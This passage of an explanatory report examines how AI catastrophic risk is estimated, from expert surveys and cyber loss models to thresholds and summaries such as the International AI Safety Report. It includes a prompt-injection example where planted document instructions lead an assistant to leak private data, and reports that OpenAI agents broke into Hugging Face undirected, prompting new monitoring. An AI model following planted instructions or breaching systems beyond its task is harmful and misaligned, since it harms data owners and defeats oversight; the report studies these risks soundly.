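Saeri and colleagues warn against this reading. They didn't ask about the chance of at least one catastrophe, and they expect the outcomes to be correlated. One reason is that a single event can count under several categories. Suppose a company rushes out a model to beat a competitor, a group uses the model to make a pathogen, and 2 million people die. The deaths could count under competitive dynamics, dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks. In the extreme case where every catastrophe also counted under dangerous capabilities, the chance of at least one would be just 21.5%.

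Separate catastrophes can also share a cause. In an invented example, AI development has a 20% chance of going badly, in which case each of the 18 risks has a 46% chance of causing a catastrophe, and an 80% chance of going well, in which case each has a 1% chance. Each risk still has a 10% chance overall, but the catastrophes tend to happen in the same futures, so the chance of at least one is about 33%, rather than the 85% it would be if the risks were independent. The experts' answers are therefore compatible with very different levels of total risk.

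The broad definition also raises the figures. In pilot tests, the team set the financial threshold for catastrophe at $10 billion, then raised it to $100 billion because some AI-related harms already cost more than $10 billion a year. If an expert added up losses over the whole five years, $20 billion a year would meet the new threshold. Millions of ordinary scams could add up to that much without any event that most people would call a catastrophe. An expert might reasonably give such losses a 10% chance and still think mass death very unlikely.

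MIT's summary of the study argues that most frameworks for governing risk would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable" and require action. This argument holds only if the 10% is a real probability of a single, well-defined event. A footnote in the paper describes the figures as a summary of expert belief, not calibrated frequencies, and says that small changes to the severity scale could move individual risks across the 10% line. The study is good evidence that many specialists are seriously worried and reasonable evidence about which risks worry them most, but much weaker evidence that any particular risk has a 10% chance of killing a million people.

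### Forecasters with a track record

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, has asked both specialists and superforecasters about AI catastrophe. Superforecasters are generalists whose past predictions were unusually accurate. Specialists often give much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters do. Saeri and colleagues cite a roughly 3% chance that AI causes human extinction this century, a figure from the institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament.

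Saeri and colleagues say their results are broadly consistent with those of forecasting platforms, to within a factor of ten. But 10% is nearly 30 times the highest tournament figure, 0.35% by 2030, and it's hard to say how much of that gap comes from the tournaments' stricter definition of catastrophe.

One way to choose between specialists and superforecasters is to look at questions that have since been resolved. In the biology trial, the forecasters overestimated how well novices would do and, by a larger margin, how much AI would help them. AISI underestimated AI when it wrongly predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into its hardest simulated network. These are only two cases, with predictions made by different people, but they suggest that there is no simple correction, such as halving every expert's estimate.

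A good record on ordinary questions is also weak evidence about very rare events. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 100 unrelated disasters a 0.1% chance, another gives each a 1% chance, and none of them happens. The probability of this outcome was 90% under the first forecaster's estimates and 37% under the second's. After 100 resolved questions, the evidence favours the first by only about 2.5 to 1, although their estimates differ by a factor of ten.

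### From a benchmark score to a sum of money

Breaking a risk into steps gives experts easier questions, and data exist for some of them. SaferAI, a research organisation, has applied this approach to cyberattacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) describes nine models, each for one combination of attacker, target and method.

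The attackers range from amateurs to the most capable states. Amateurs send phishing emails, which trick people into giving away money or passwords. More skilled criminals steal data, sell stolen logins, flood websites with traffic, or use ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays. Two models cover sabotage of small and large infrastructure sites, and another covers state espionage.

Each model estimates a yearly loss by multiplying four factors:

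loss per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Murray and colleagues measure all harm in dollars, including harm that isn't mainly financial. They cite an estimate that cybercrime already costs hundreds of billions of dollars a year. AI would have to account for only part of that to pass the MIT study's financial threshold for catastrophe.

To work out the chance of success, they divide the attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of hackers' methods. It lists 14 types of step, such as getting into a network, running malicious code and moving from one machine to another. A model includes only the steps whose failure would end the attack. The chance of success is then

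P(success) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × P(step 3, given step 2) × …

The team first used police data, security companies' reports and past cases to estimate baselines for attackers who get no useful help from AI. An outside expert reviewed each baseline. The team then used two benchmarks to estimate how AI would change each factor. Cybench consists of 40 hacking puzzles, which the team ranked by the fastest human team's solving time. BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them.

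The team picked five tasks of increasing difficulty from each benchmark. For each task, experts estimated the factor assuming that attackers had an AI able to solve that task and all the easier ones. For example, they might estimate how often a ransomware gang would get into a small company's network if its AI could solve the third task but not the fourth. If a new model later solves the fourth task, anyone can look up the corresponding estimate without consulting the experts again.

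Collecting estimates from experts takes a lot of work. The model of ransomware attacks on small companies has ten factors, so each expert had to make 50 estimates and then revise them after a group discussion. Nine of the 43 experts the team approached agreed to take part. Human experts made estimates for only this one of the nine models. For the other eight, the team asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to make the estimates while playing five imaginary cybersecurity experts.

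The link between puzzles and attacks is the weakest part of the method. There is no data on how much more often a gang succeeds when its AI can solve a harder puzzle, so the experts had to guess. Neither benchmark tests deception, which matters a great deal in phishing, so the experts had to infer how convincing a model's emails would be from how well it exploits software.

### How the uncertainty is carried through

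For each factor, the experts gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lay between the two. The team turned these answers into probability distributions. This matters because experts tend to give the most likely value, which can be well below the average. For factors such as the damage from an attack, the team used a distribution whose average is

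(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6.

If the damage is most likely $20 million but could be anything from $10 million to $150 million, the average is $40 million. Using only the best guess would understate the expected loss by half.

A Monte Carlo simulation then picks an expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's distributions, and multiplies the values to get one possible yearly loss. After many repetitions, the spread of the results shows how uncertain the total is. Drawing all the values in each run from one expert makes sense because someone who thinks AI helps a lot with one step probably thinks it helps with others. If the simulation mixed the experts' answers, their optimism and pessimism would partly cancel out, and the range would look too narrow.

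A small chain shows how sensitive the total can be. All of the numbers in this table are invented.

| Factor | First estimate | One step doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 200 | 200 |
| Attempts per group per year | 30 | 30 |
| Chance of getting into the network | 20% | 40% |
| Chance of running malicious code, once inside | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of gaining control of the main servers | 40% | 40% |
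| Chance of locking the files before anyone reacts | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that the whole attack succeeds | 2% | 4% |
| Damage per success | $2 million | $2 million |
| Loss per year | $240 million | $480 million |

When a model multiplies its factors, doubling any one of them doubles the risk estimate. If nobody knows whether groups get into a network 20% or 40% of the time, the estimate is uncertain by a factor of two, even with good police data on the number of groups.

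Several small changes can combine to produce a much larger loss. If AI raised the chance of success at each of the four steps by a fifth, the attack would succeed about twice as often. If it also increased both the number of groups and the number of attempts by half, the yearly loss would rise from $240 million to about $1.1 billion.

If each of the four steps were wrong by a factor of two in the same direction, the loss could be as low as $15 million or as high as $3.8 billion. Independent errors would usually partly offset one another, so the total would typically be wrong by a factor of about four. But if all four estimates rest on a single mistaken belief, such as an exaggerated view of what AI can do, the wider range applies.

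### What the nine models found

The simulations used two levels of AI capability. The first was the best available in October 2025, which the team represented with Claude Sonnet 4.5's 55% on Cybench and an OpenAI coding agent's 12.5% on BountyBench. The second was an AI that could reliably solve every task in both benchmarks.

At the October 2025 level, AI raised the estimated loss in seven of the nine models, most of all for phishing by amateurs. The estimated losses were significantly higher still at the second level. None of the four factors explained most of the increase across the models, and neither skilled nor unskilled attackers consistently benefited more from AI.

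In the other two models, which cover espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, the estimated loss fell when attackers had AI at the October 2025 level. This was partly because Claude, in the role of the imaginary experts, predicted that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. That prediction seems to conflict with Anthropic's report of state hackers who handed most of an espionage campaign to Claude, although nobody knows how well the hackers would have done without it. Murray and colleagues also identify a statistical reason. The baseline ranges had long upper tails, and Claude often replaced them with narrower, more symmetrical ones, which lowers the average even if the most likely value stays the same.

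Using Claude in place of experts affected the results. Claude and human experts both made estimates for the model of ransomware attacks on small companies. Claude's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage they do, were up to 70% lower. Multiplying the estimates together compounded these differences, and in some cases the increase in total risk calculated from the experts' estimates was more than ten times the increase calculated from Claude's.

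The human estimates weren't obviously right either. One expert's estimate for attackers with AI was a third of the baseline for attackers without it, apparently because the expert ignored the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty. The team also checked whether experts whose guesses were far from the group's average gave wider ranges, as people who know they might be wrong should. Some of these experts gave wider ranges, but others barely widened theirs.

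The models leave out several factors that could raise or lower their risk estimates. They don't account for defenders responding to better attacks, perhaps with AI of their own. They assume attackers can use all of the AI's abilities, so refusals and filters don't lower the estimates. They may also underestimate rare, enormous losses, because the experts gave ranges for the average damage and not for the worst case. This last omission matters most for catastrophic risk, where a few attacks could cause most of the harm.

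The risk models also give the same estimate for every AI that can solve the hardest task in a benchmark, however much more capable some of them are. By December 2026, OpenAI's models could take over the hardest simulated company network that AISI had built, so simulated networks would now be a more useful basis for the estimates than hacking puzzles.

### Covering more risks in less detail

Nine detailed models cover only a small part of one risk, and Murray and colleagues accept that their method can't handle a completely new type of attack. Wisakanto and colleagues designed their framework to give rough answers about many risks rather than precise answers about a few. It adapts probabilistic risk assessment, which became prominent in the Apollo space programme and which nuclear engineers use to trace how a reactor core might be damaged.

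Assessors work through a list of an AI system's capabilities, areas of knowledge and means of acting on the world, along with the parts of society it could harm. For each item, they ask what would become possible if it were as strong as it plausibly could be while everything else stayed the same. For example, they might ask what a system with ordinary planning skills could do if it had an expert's knowledge of biology.

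They then trace the steps from that item to a harm, or start from a harm and work backwards. For example, an attacker could add a document with hidden instructions to the company documents that an AI assistant consults. The assistant could later retrieve it while answering a routine question, follow the instructions, and send private data to the attacker. Testing only whether the assistant refuses harmful requests would miss this path.

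Assessors rate the severity of each path on a six-level scale, from marginal to globally catastrophic, and assign its likelihood to a band. A spreadsheet combines these ratings into a report card for the system. When the paper was written, the tool was an early version in its first user tests, so there is little evidence yet about whether different teams would reach similar results.

| | SaferAI's cyber models | Wisakanto and colleagues' framework |
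|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Nine types of cyberattack | Any risk from an AI system to society |
| Source of the estimates | Nine experts for one model, Claude for the rest | The assessors, using whatever evidence they have |
| Form of the answer | A distribution of yearly losses in dollars | Bands of severity and likelihood |
| New kinds of harm | Left out | Assessors search for them |
| Main weakness | The link from benchmark scores to real attacks | Rough judgements that depend on the team |

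One of the framework's rules could distort the total. When assessors disagree, they discuss their reasons and choose the highest reasonable estimate, to avoid underestimating the risk. This is prudent for a single estimate, but the errors can compound when several estimates are multiplied together. If each band covers a factor of ten and a team rounds up by one band at each of four steps, the final estimate will be 10,000 times too high. A government that compared this figure with a best estimate from another method could misjudge which risk was larger.

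### A threshold with a probability in it

In their safety frameworks, AI developers mostly say they will act once a model reaches a certain capability. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) criticises the cyber versions of these thresholds because many use undefined words such as "meaningful" and "significant", and treat a model as either safe or dangerous. The paper proposes calculating the probability that a risk is intolerable and updating it as evidence comes in.

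The proposed tool is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each point stands for something uncertain and arrows show what influences what. SaferAI's models are also Bayesian networks. A network for phishing might have points for the quality of AI-written emails, the number of attackers and the strength of email filters, with arrows leading to the amount of money stolen.

Here is a very small network, again with invented numbers. Analysts think there is a 20% chance that a new model can write attack code as well as an expert. If it can, they put the chance of intolerable losses at 30%, and if it can't, at 5%. The overall chance is

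0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 10%.

The model then passes a test that 90% of expert-level models would pass, but so would 30% of weaker ones. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it is at expert level rises from 20% to 43%:

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.43.

The chance of intolerable losses rises from 10% to about 16%. If the developer had promised to add safeguards at 15%, it would now have to add them, even though nobody had shown that the model was at expert level. Under a yes-or-no threshold, the developer could have spent weeks arguing about whether the test was conclusive.

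Analysts can also change one point in the network at a time to see which advance in AI would do most to push the risk over the threshold, or which defence would reduce it most.

The result still depends on the numbers in the network. If the analysts had started with a 5% chance of expert-level code instead of 20%, the same test result would have left the risk at about 8%, well below the threshold. These starting estimates, or priors, matter as much here as they do when counting catastrophes that haven't happened. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that data on AI-enabled attacks is scarce, and that security companies may exaggerate threats such as phishing to sell their products. Analysts would also have to keep revising the network as attackers changed their methods. Even a perfect calculation wouldn't determine what counts as intolerable, which Jackson and colleagues describe as a question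 for society rather than statistics.

One suggested way to check a network is to give it only the data available before a known incident and see whether it predicts what happened. The test could use a 2025 case in which a criminal with limited skills used an AI coding agent to steal data from 17 organisations in a month and demand ransoms of up to $500,000. A network that gave such a campaign almost no chance would need revising. However, one incident is limited evidence, and analysts who already know about it may build a network that fits it.

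### False precision

One objection to this work is that it makes guesses look like measurements. The MIT study puts dangerous capabilities at 21.5% and weapons and cyberattacks at 21.0%, but their 95% ranges overlap almost completely, so the half-point difference isn't meaningful. SaferAI's simulations can produce a detailed curve of possible losses, but running more of them doesn't improve the guesses that went into it. Readers may trust the curve more than the experts trusted their own answers.

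Someone who wants a particular result can also exploit false precision. In the invented ransomware chain, changing one guess from 40% to 20% halved the estimated yearly loss. A company eager to release a model could choose the lower guess, get a total just under some limit, and defend every number as reasonable.

Wisakanto and colleagues' bands partly address this objection. A band of $100 million to $1 billion would include both totals from the ransomware chain, without implying that anyone could tell them apart. But losses of $900 million and $1.1 billion would fall in different bands, and a company could argue about the boundary much as it might argue about an exact figure.

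Another option is to use probability distributions, which show a range instead of a single value, but the range is also a guess. Claude's ranges were often too narrow to match the baseline, and some human experts were no less confident when they disagreed with everyone else. A narrow range based on little evidence may mislead people more than a single number would, because the uncertainty seems to have been accounted for already.

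Murray and colleagues reply that published numbers let experts find out exactly where they disagree. Two people who both call a risk "significant" may not know whether they agree. If one thinks AI will double the number of ransomware gangs and the other thinks it will double each gang's chance of getting into a network, they can look for different evidence about each claim. A developer that releases a model without putting a number on its risk is still relying on a guess, because it has judged the risk acceptable.

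This reply is convincing for a model with visible steps, but less so for a single probability of catastrophe. When SaferAI's espionage result looked wrong, the team could trace part of the problem to Claude's narrow ranges because it had recorded the estimates for each factor. The MIT experts gave reasons for their ratings, but a reader who doubts the 21.5% can't tell whether to question the number of attackers, the power of the models or the weakness of the safeguards.

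Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures, and suggest using the models to compare risks and set priorities. Comparisons are safer, but they can also be wrong. For example, Claude's estimates were much lower than the experts' for quantities and about the same for probabilities. A defender who relied on Claude's estimates might spend too much on making attacks fail and too little on preparing for more attackers.

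They also ask readers not to treat the results as forecasts. That is fair for a first attempt, but researchers can use events to correct a model only if they commit to some predictions. A good first prediction would be the number of ransomware attacks on small companies next year, because police and insurers could at least partly check it.

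## How platforms select and summarise the evidence

Before they decide something about AI, officials are more likely to read a summary of the evidence on a website or in an official report than a laboratory trial, nine risk models and an incident database. Somebody chooses what goes into that summary, and those choices can change its message even if every sentence is accurate.

Suppose a curator is preparing a web page on AI and biological weapons. News archives would yield almost no cases, while research papers would yield plenty of material, mostly about what models can do. The choice of where to search therefore affects how dangerous AI looks. The curator also needs a rule for which sources to include. Requiring peer review would exclude a lot of recent work, because AI researchers often post their results long before a journal publishes them.

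The curator then has to grade the remaining evidence. For the Active Site trial, "one trial of mid-2025 models found no large effect" has the right level of confidence, while "AI gives novices little help" is too strong because the trial couldn't rule out a smaller effect. Even the first summary would need an update now that other researchers have re-examined why the novices failed. The choice of reviewers also matters, because a biologist might notice different mistakes from a statistician.

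Grading works better when it separates the strength of the evidence from the severity of the harm. A single "risk level" could give the same rating to a moderate harm with thousands of documented victims and an enormous harm that has never happened. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) rates evidence and severity in separate columns. It lists strong evidence for cyberattacks and fraud, but limited real-world exposure for catastrophic risks, where the evidence comes mainly from capability tests and expert assessments.

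### AI Risk Explorer

AI Risk Explorer, a project of the Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales (ORCG), is a website of curated information on AI risk scenarios. ORCG studies global catastrophes with a focus on Latin America. Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, recommended a grant of $212,510 over two years to support the site, with the aim of improving AI policy by giving policymakers and researchers accessible, high-quality information. Good Ventures' *Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales* dates the award to October 2024.

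A site organised around scenarios can cover a catastrophe that has never happened, which an incident database can't do. For example, a page on an AI-enabled pandemic could combine results from virology tests and novice trials with evidence on the security of companies that sell DNA. But somebody has to pick the scenarios, and evidence that doesn't fit any of them may never appear. The grant description states the site's purpose but gives no rules for choosing or grading evidence, which readers would need to know how much weight to give an entry.

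The grant runs for two years from October 2024, so it ends in about October 2026. A guide to AI risk goes out of date within months if its editors run out of money.

### The MIT Repository and Navigator

Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) built the MIT AI Risk Repository by searching systematically for existing frameworks that classify AI risks and extracting the individual risks from them. They have since expanded the database, which lists 1,612 risks from 65 frameworks, sorted into common categories.

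Sorting documents into common categories shows which risks each one leaves out. When the Repository launched, it had 23 subdomains. The most comprehensive document covered 70% of them, according to Kobie's *MIT just launched a new database tracking the biggest AI risks*. A company relying on that document would therefore have overlooked about seven kinds of risk.

The team keeps adding frameworks. In December 2025 it added one from Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, which runs the monitoring platform described earlier. That framework divides risks into misuse, loss of control, accidents and systemic risks, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025).

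*Introducing the AI Risk Navigator* (Michaels, Saeri and Slattery, April 2026) presented a website that connects the Repository to MIT's other datasets. A user picks one of the current 24 subdomains and sees the published risks, reported incidents, and relevant laws and policies side by side. MIT also has a dataset of mitigations, but Michaels was still exploring how to match them systematically to the risks they reduce.

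The Navigator offers "co-location rather than synthesis": it puts the datasets side by side and leaves the reader to connect them. This avoids hiding a curator's judgement in a summary, but a hurried reader may draw the wrong conclusions. For example, the governance documents lean towards American sources, so a risk addressed mainly by Asian laws could look unregulated.

Using the same categories everywhere also repeats any weakness in them. The Navigator, like the MIT expert study, puts weapons and cyberattacks in one subdomain, so someone looking for AI-enabled pandemics has to separate them from cyberattacks by hand.

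### Much discussed, rarely reported

Michaels and colleagues suggest that researchers look for risks with extensive academic coverage but few documented incidents. Weapons and cyberattacks, which the MIT experts gave one of the highest chances of catastrophe, are a good example. An older page of MIT's incident tracker attributed 426 incidents to malicious actors, and 329 of those were fraud, scams or targeted manipulation. The other 97, about 8% of all incidents in the tracker, were weapons, cyberattacks, surveillance and large influence operations combined.

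The gap may mean that the harm hasn't happened yet. This is the most likely explanation for biological weapons, where the literature is about what future models might allow. For cyberattacks, underreporting probably explains some of the gap.

A third explanation is that the incident appears on another page. The Navigator's incident data lists each incident under only one domain, even if it belongs to several. An editor could reasonably file the Hugging Face breach as a cyberattack or as a failure of AI safety. Whichever they chose, a reader of the other page would see one fewer incident.

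The amount of literature on a risk doesn't measure how likely it is. Researchers can write papers about unlikely risks, and frameworks borrow from one another, so 40 mentions of a risk could come from three original arguments.

Even the incident counts depend on who classified the incidents. A page of the AI Incident Database that uses MIT's categories lists 253 incidents in which a system lacked capability or robustness, and 193 of fraud and scams. MIT's page had 329 incidents of fraud, and its percentages imply only about 270 for the whole domain of AI failures. Fraud therefore outnumbers AI failures on MIT's page but not on the database's own. The pages may cover different parts of the database, or their classifiers may have disagreed.

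### How the International AI Safety Report is made

The *International AI Safety Report* is a synthesis, so writing it requires judgement about what the evidence shows overall. Governments asked for the series at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain. The UK government commissioned the 2026 edition, and AISI houses its secretariat (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, 2026).

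Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chaired the team of more than 30 people who wrote the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Outside specialists commented on early drafts. Senior researchers, an advisory panel, and reviewers from companies and civil society then commented on a full draft. The writers decided which comments to accept and had full discretion over the content, according to Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026).

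Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated a member of the panel. The countries include China but not the United States, where many of the leading developers are based. American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft, did review the draft.

The report contains no policy recommendations, which probably makes it easier for governments that disagree about regulation to support it. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly created in 2025, takes a similar approach. Its *Preliminary Report* (2026) aims to be relevant to policy without prescribing it, and to record disagreements as well as consensus.

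A report that makes no recommendations still influences its readers through the topics it chooses. The 2026 edition dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects to concentrate on risks from the most capable models. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises that drew on this edition, held for senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In the scenario, the officials played cabinet members while criminals exploited a fictional government-backed model for cyberattacks. Nobody told the officials which policy to adopt, but the crisis they rehearsed involved cyberattacks rather than, for example, privacy.

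Readers may also interpret expressions of confidence differently. In a table on cyber threats, Bengio and colleagues judge that AI is "very likely" to have contributed to the rise in phishing and deepfakes, "likely" to have contributed to influence operations, and probably secondary to other factors in data theft. The table gives no probabilities for these terms. In the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), "very likely" means at least 90%. Some readers may assume the same here, while others may take it to mean 75%. The table does give reasons that readers can check, such as several sources reporting that multiple attackers had used AI.

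Keeping the report current is harder. The 2026 edition, released on 3 February, covers evidence published before December 2025. Bengio and colleagues wrote, accurately at the time, that nobody had reported AI carrying out a real cyberattack from start to finish. Five months after the release, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone directing them. The sentence is still in the report, and a reader now could easily take it as current.

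The team had already faced this problem with the first edition, published in January 2025. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) explained why they were publishing an early update. That update, on capabilities, came out on 15 October (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *First key update*, 2025), and a second, on safeguards, followed on 25 November (*Second key update*, 2025). The updates add new evidence, but old copies of the report and the articles that quoted them remain unchanged.

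### What happened to 77%

A result can change as it passes from one summary to the next. One example in the report is a figure from the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. The organisers planted flaws in widely used software, and the finalists built AI systems to find and fix them.

| Where the result appears | What a reader learns |
|---|---|
| DARPA's announcement, August 2025 | The seven finalists' systems together found 54 of 70 planted flaws, which is 77% |
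| International report, main text | One AI system found 77% of the planted flaws, and some that nobody had planted |
| International report, key points of the cyber section | An AI agent found 77% of the flaws in real software and placed in the top 5% of over 400 teams |
| International report, executive summary | An AI agent found 77% of the flaws in real software |
| BISI's summary of the report | AI agents reached the top 5% in cybersecurity competitions |

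The first change presented the combined result of seven systems as the result of one. These can differ a lot. If seven systems each found a random 19% of the flaws, together they would find about 77%.

The word "planted" disappeared next, and without it the 77% has no known denominator. DARPA could calculate the percentage because it knew how many flaws it had put in, but the same calculation is impossible for real software because nobody knows how many flaws it contains.

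The ranking doesn't fit this contest either, since all seven teams in its final used AI. It probably comes from a different competition, which the key points combine with DARPA's. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a summary by a British think tank, repeats the ranking but changes "competition" to "competitions".

The main text describes an AI system that placed in the top 3% of a hacking contest for high-school students but solved none of the challenges in a professional one. The executive summary, which includes the 77% figure, also omits the failure in the professional contest.

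The broad message was still accurate, because the systems did find real flaws, and AI has become much better at hacking since. But the number was no longer usable in a risk model. An analyst might enter 77% as the chance that one AI finds a given flaw, which nobody had measured.

### One study, several summaries

BISI also reports that 23% of high-performing biological AI tools have potential for misuse. The figure probably comes from the assessment that RAND describes, since that assessment rated 13 of 57 tools (23%) "Red". It rated another 15 "Amber", meaning that they needed closer review case by case. If "potential for misuse" includes the Amber tools, the share is 49%.

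A reader who sees the 23% figure in several places might conclude that several teams reached the same result, although it comes from one team that rated 57 tools once. Summaries for particular professions, such as Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 examines AI capabilities, risks and safeguards* (2026) for lawyers, add to the repetition. Readers can avoid this mistake by tracing each claim to the original study and counting studies instead of mentions. The international report's 1,451 references make this possible, but it takes time, and the 77% figure shows that even a careful team with many reviewers can miss an error.

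Many of those references are to company publications, which the report appears to mark with an asterisk. All four references for the claim that state-linked groups use AI to improve their hacking have that mark. The report also repeats Anthropic's estimate of how much of the 2025 espionage campaign AI carried out, though it attributes the figure to a developer and doesn't present it as established.

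Curators can reduce their dependence on developers by running tests themselves. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* explains that Concordia runs its platform partly because developers' self-assessments lack standardisation and independent verification. Such tests can measure what a model can do but not how people misuse it, since only the companies can see most of the conversations. For misuse figures, labelling the source may be the best available safeguard.

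### The results nobody publishes

A criminal who tries an AI tool, finds it useless and gives up doesn't appear in any company's report. Researchers also have less reason to write up an experiment in which nothing happened. Suppose 20 teams test whether AI helps with a task when in fact it makes no difference. At the usual 5% standard, there is a 64% chance that at least one team gets a significant result by luck. If only the teams with significant results publish, the curator will find an effect that doesn't exist.

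Medical researchers are asked to register trials before they start, so that others can notice when results are missing. A curator of AI evidence could keep a similar list of announced tests and check what happened to each one. The international report does part of this job by listing gaps in the evidence for each risk and stating when nobody has reported an event. The Repository is less suited to the job because it collects risks named in frameworks, so a paper arguing that some danger is negligible would add little to it.

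### Who pays, and who writes

Catalogues of AI risks usually come from people who are concerned about those risks. ORCG exists to reduce global catastrophic risks, and Open Philanthropy paid for AI Risk Explorer from its programme on potential risks from advanced AI. Under its new name, Coefficient Giving, it also supported the fellowship in which Michaels built the Navigator.

This can affect which subjects receive attention, though it doesn't make their data wrong. ORCG (2024) reported that its AI work had funding through 2025 while other important areas were short of money. If funders worry most about catastrophic AI risks, platforms will have more evidence about those risks to curate, and readers may then take the amount of evidence as a sign of how serious the risks are.

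Some of the people who summarise the evidence in the international report also produce it. Malcolm Murray of SaferAI, which built the cyber risk models, led a chapter. Charlotte Stix, who proposed the grading of loss-of-control outcomes, was in the writing group. AISI tests models and also hosts the report's secretariat. This overlap would be hard to avoid in a small field, because someone with no stake in the subject is unlikely to know enough about it.

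The report's main safeguards are that it names its contributors and their affiliations and includes people who disagree. Arvind Narayanan was a senior adviser and Sayash Kapoor was in the writing group, and both are known for arguing that AI is a normal technology whose effects will arrive gradually. But readers can't tell from a list of names whether a sceptic's comments changed anything. The IPCC publishes its reviewers' comments with the authors' replies. If the AI report did the same, outsiders could see which objections the writers rejected, and why.

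## How evidence becomes thresholds and policy guidance

A summary of the evidence doesn't oblige anyone to act, so developers and some governments try to create that obligation by setting thresholds. A threshold is a level of an indicator at which they have said they will act.

A riverside town whose lowest streets flood when the water gauge reads five metres might require the fire chief to evacuate them at four. This rule specifies what to measure, the threshold, a margin for error, the response and who must carry it out. If it only required "appropriate action when the river is high", the chief could wait until the streets flooded without breaking it.

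Thresholds for AI are hard to set because nobody knows at what test score a model becomes able to cause a catastrophe. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) recommends that a developer first state the most risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity, and then choose one indicator of how dangerous a model is and another of how well its safeguards work. If the danger indicator reaches its threshold, the safeguard indicator must reach its own threshold too, or the developer pauses. For example, once a model can break into half of a set of well-defended test networks, its filters might have to stop 999 in every 1,000 attempts to use it for hacking.

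The margin has to cover how much a model could improve between a test and the response, and how much the test might underestimate it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model becomes dangerous when it scores 60% on some test. Scores rise by 3 points a month, the developer tests every two months, and new safeguards take another month to install, so the score could rise by 9 points before the safeguards are ready. The testers might also underestimate the model by 10 points, about as much as AISI once gained by improving its scaffold. The developer should then start installing safeguards when the model scores 60 − 9 − 10 = 41%.

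OpenAI adopted a fairly complete trigger after its agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that automated monitors now watch its most capable models during training and tests that involve tools. If the monitors find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In June, by contrast, staff had let the ExploitGym run continue after a genuine alert. The new monitoring uses a lot of computing power, about 20% as much as the work it monitors.

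### Reading the gauge for biology

Few thresholds can be read directly from a measurement. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework describes two levels of dangerous capability. In biology, a model is "High" if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known threat. It is "Critical" if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or complete the whole engineering process without human help. Because these levels are defined in words, OpenAI also gives each test an "indicative threshold", a score at which the model may have reached the level.

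OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports four tests for the High level. Astra often refused to answer, so OpenAI also calculated Astra's score with every refusal counted as a correct answer.

| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Fixing errors in published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
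| Knowledge that usually comes from practice | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Fixing errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The adjustment changes the result of one test. The test of practical knowledge has 60 questions, so Astra's scores correspond to 38 correct answers and 16 refusals. Astra would have reached the threshold of 48 if it had correctly answered at least 10 of the 16 questions it refused. The score does not show whether it could have. OpenAI assumed that it could, counted three of the four thresholds as crossed, and treated Astra as High.

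The thresholds are also uncertain. Three of them are roughly the score that only the best fifth of human experts exceeded. For the unpublished protocols, OpenAI tested just 12 experts, so two or three people's results determined the threshold. Outscoring a specialist is also very different from helping a novice build a weapon, as the Active Site trial showed. OpenAI describes the High rating as precautionary and accepts that further laboratory trials could change it.

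For the Critical level, OpenAI used four tests of advanced biological design, and Astra met none of the thresholds. It came closest when predicting which altered versions of a virus used in gene therapy would assemble properly, scoring 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. OpenAI based three of these thresholds partly on a survey of 14 outside experts and acknowledges that setting them was difficult.

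### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

The cyber results have no stated thresholds, so OpenAI had to compare them directly with its description of the Critical level. It wrote that description in April 2025, when none of its models were near that level. A model reaches the Critical level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected, critical systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

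In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. Tests over the previous few days had led to this conclusion. Without waiting for proof, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and extended its monitoring to all uses of the model as an agent.

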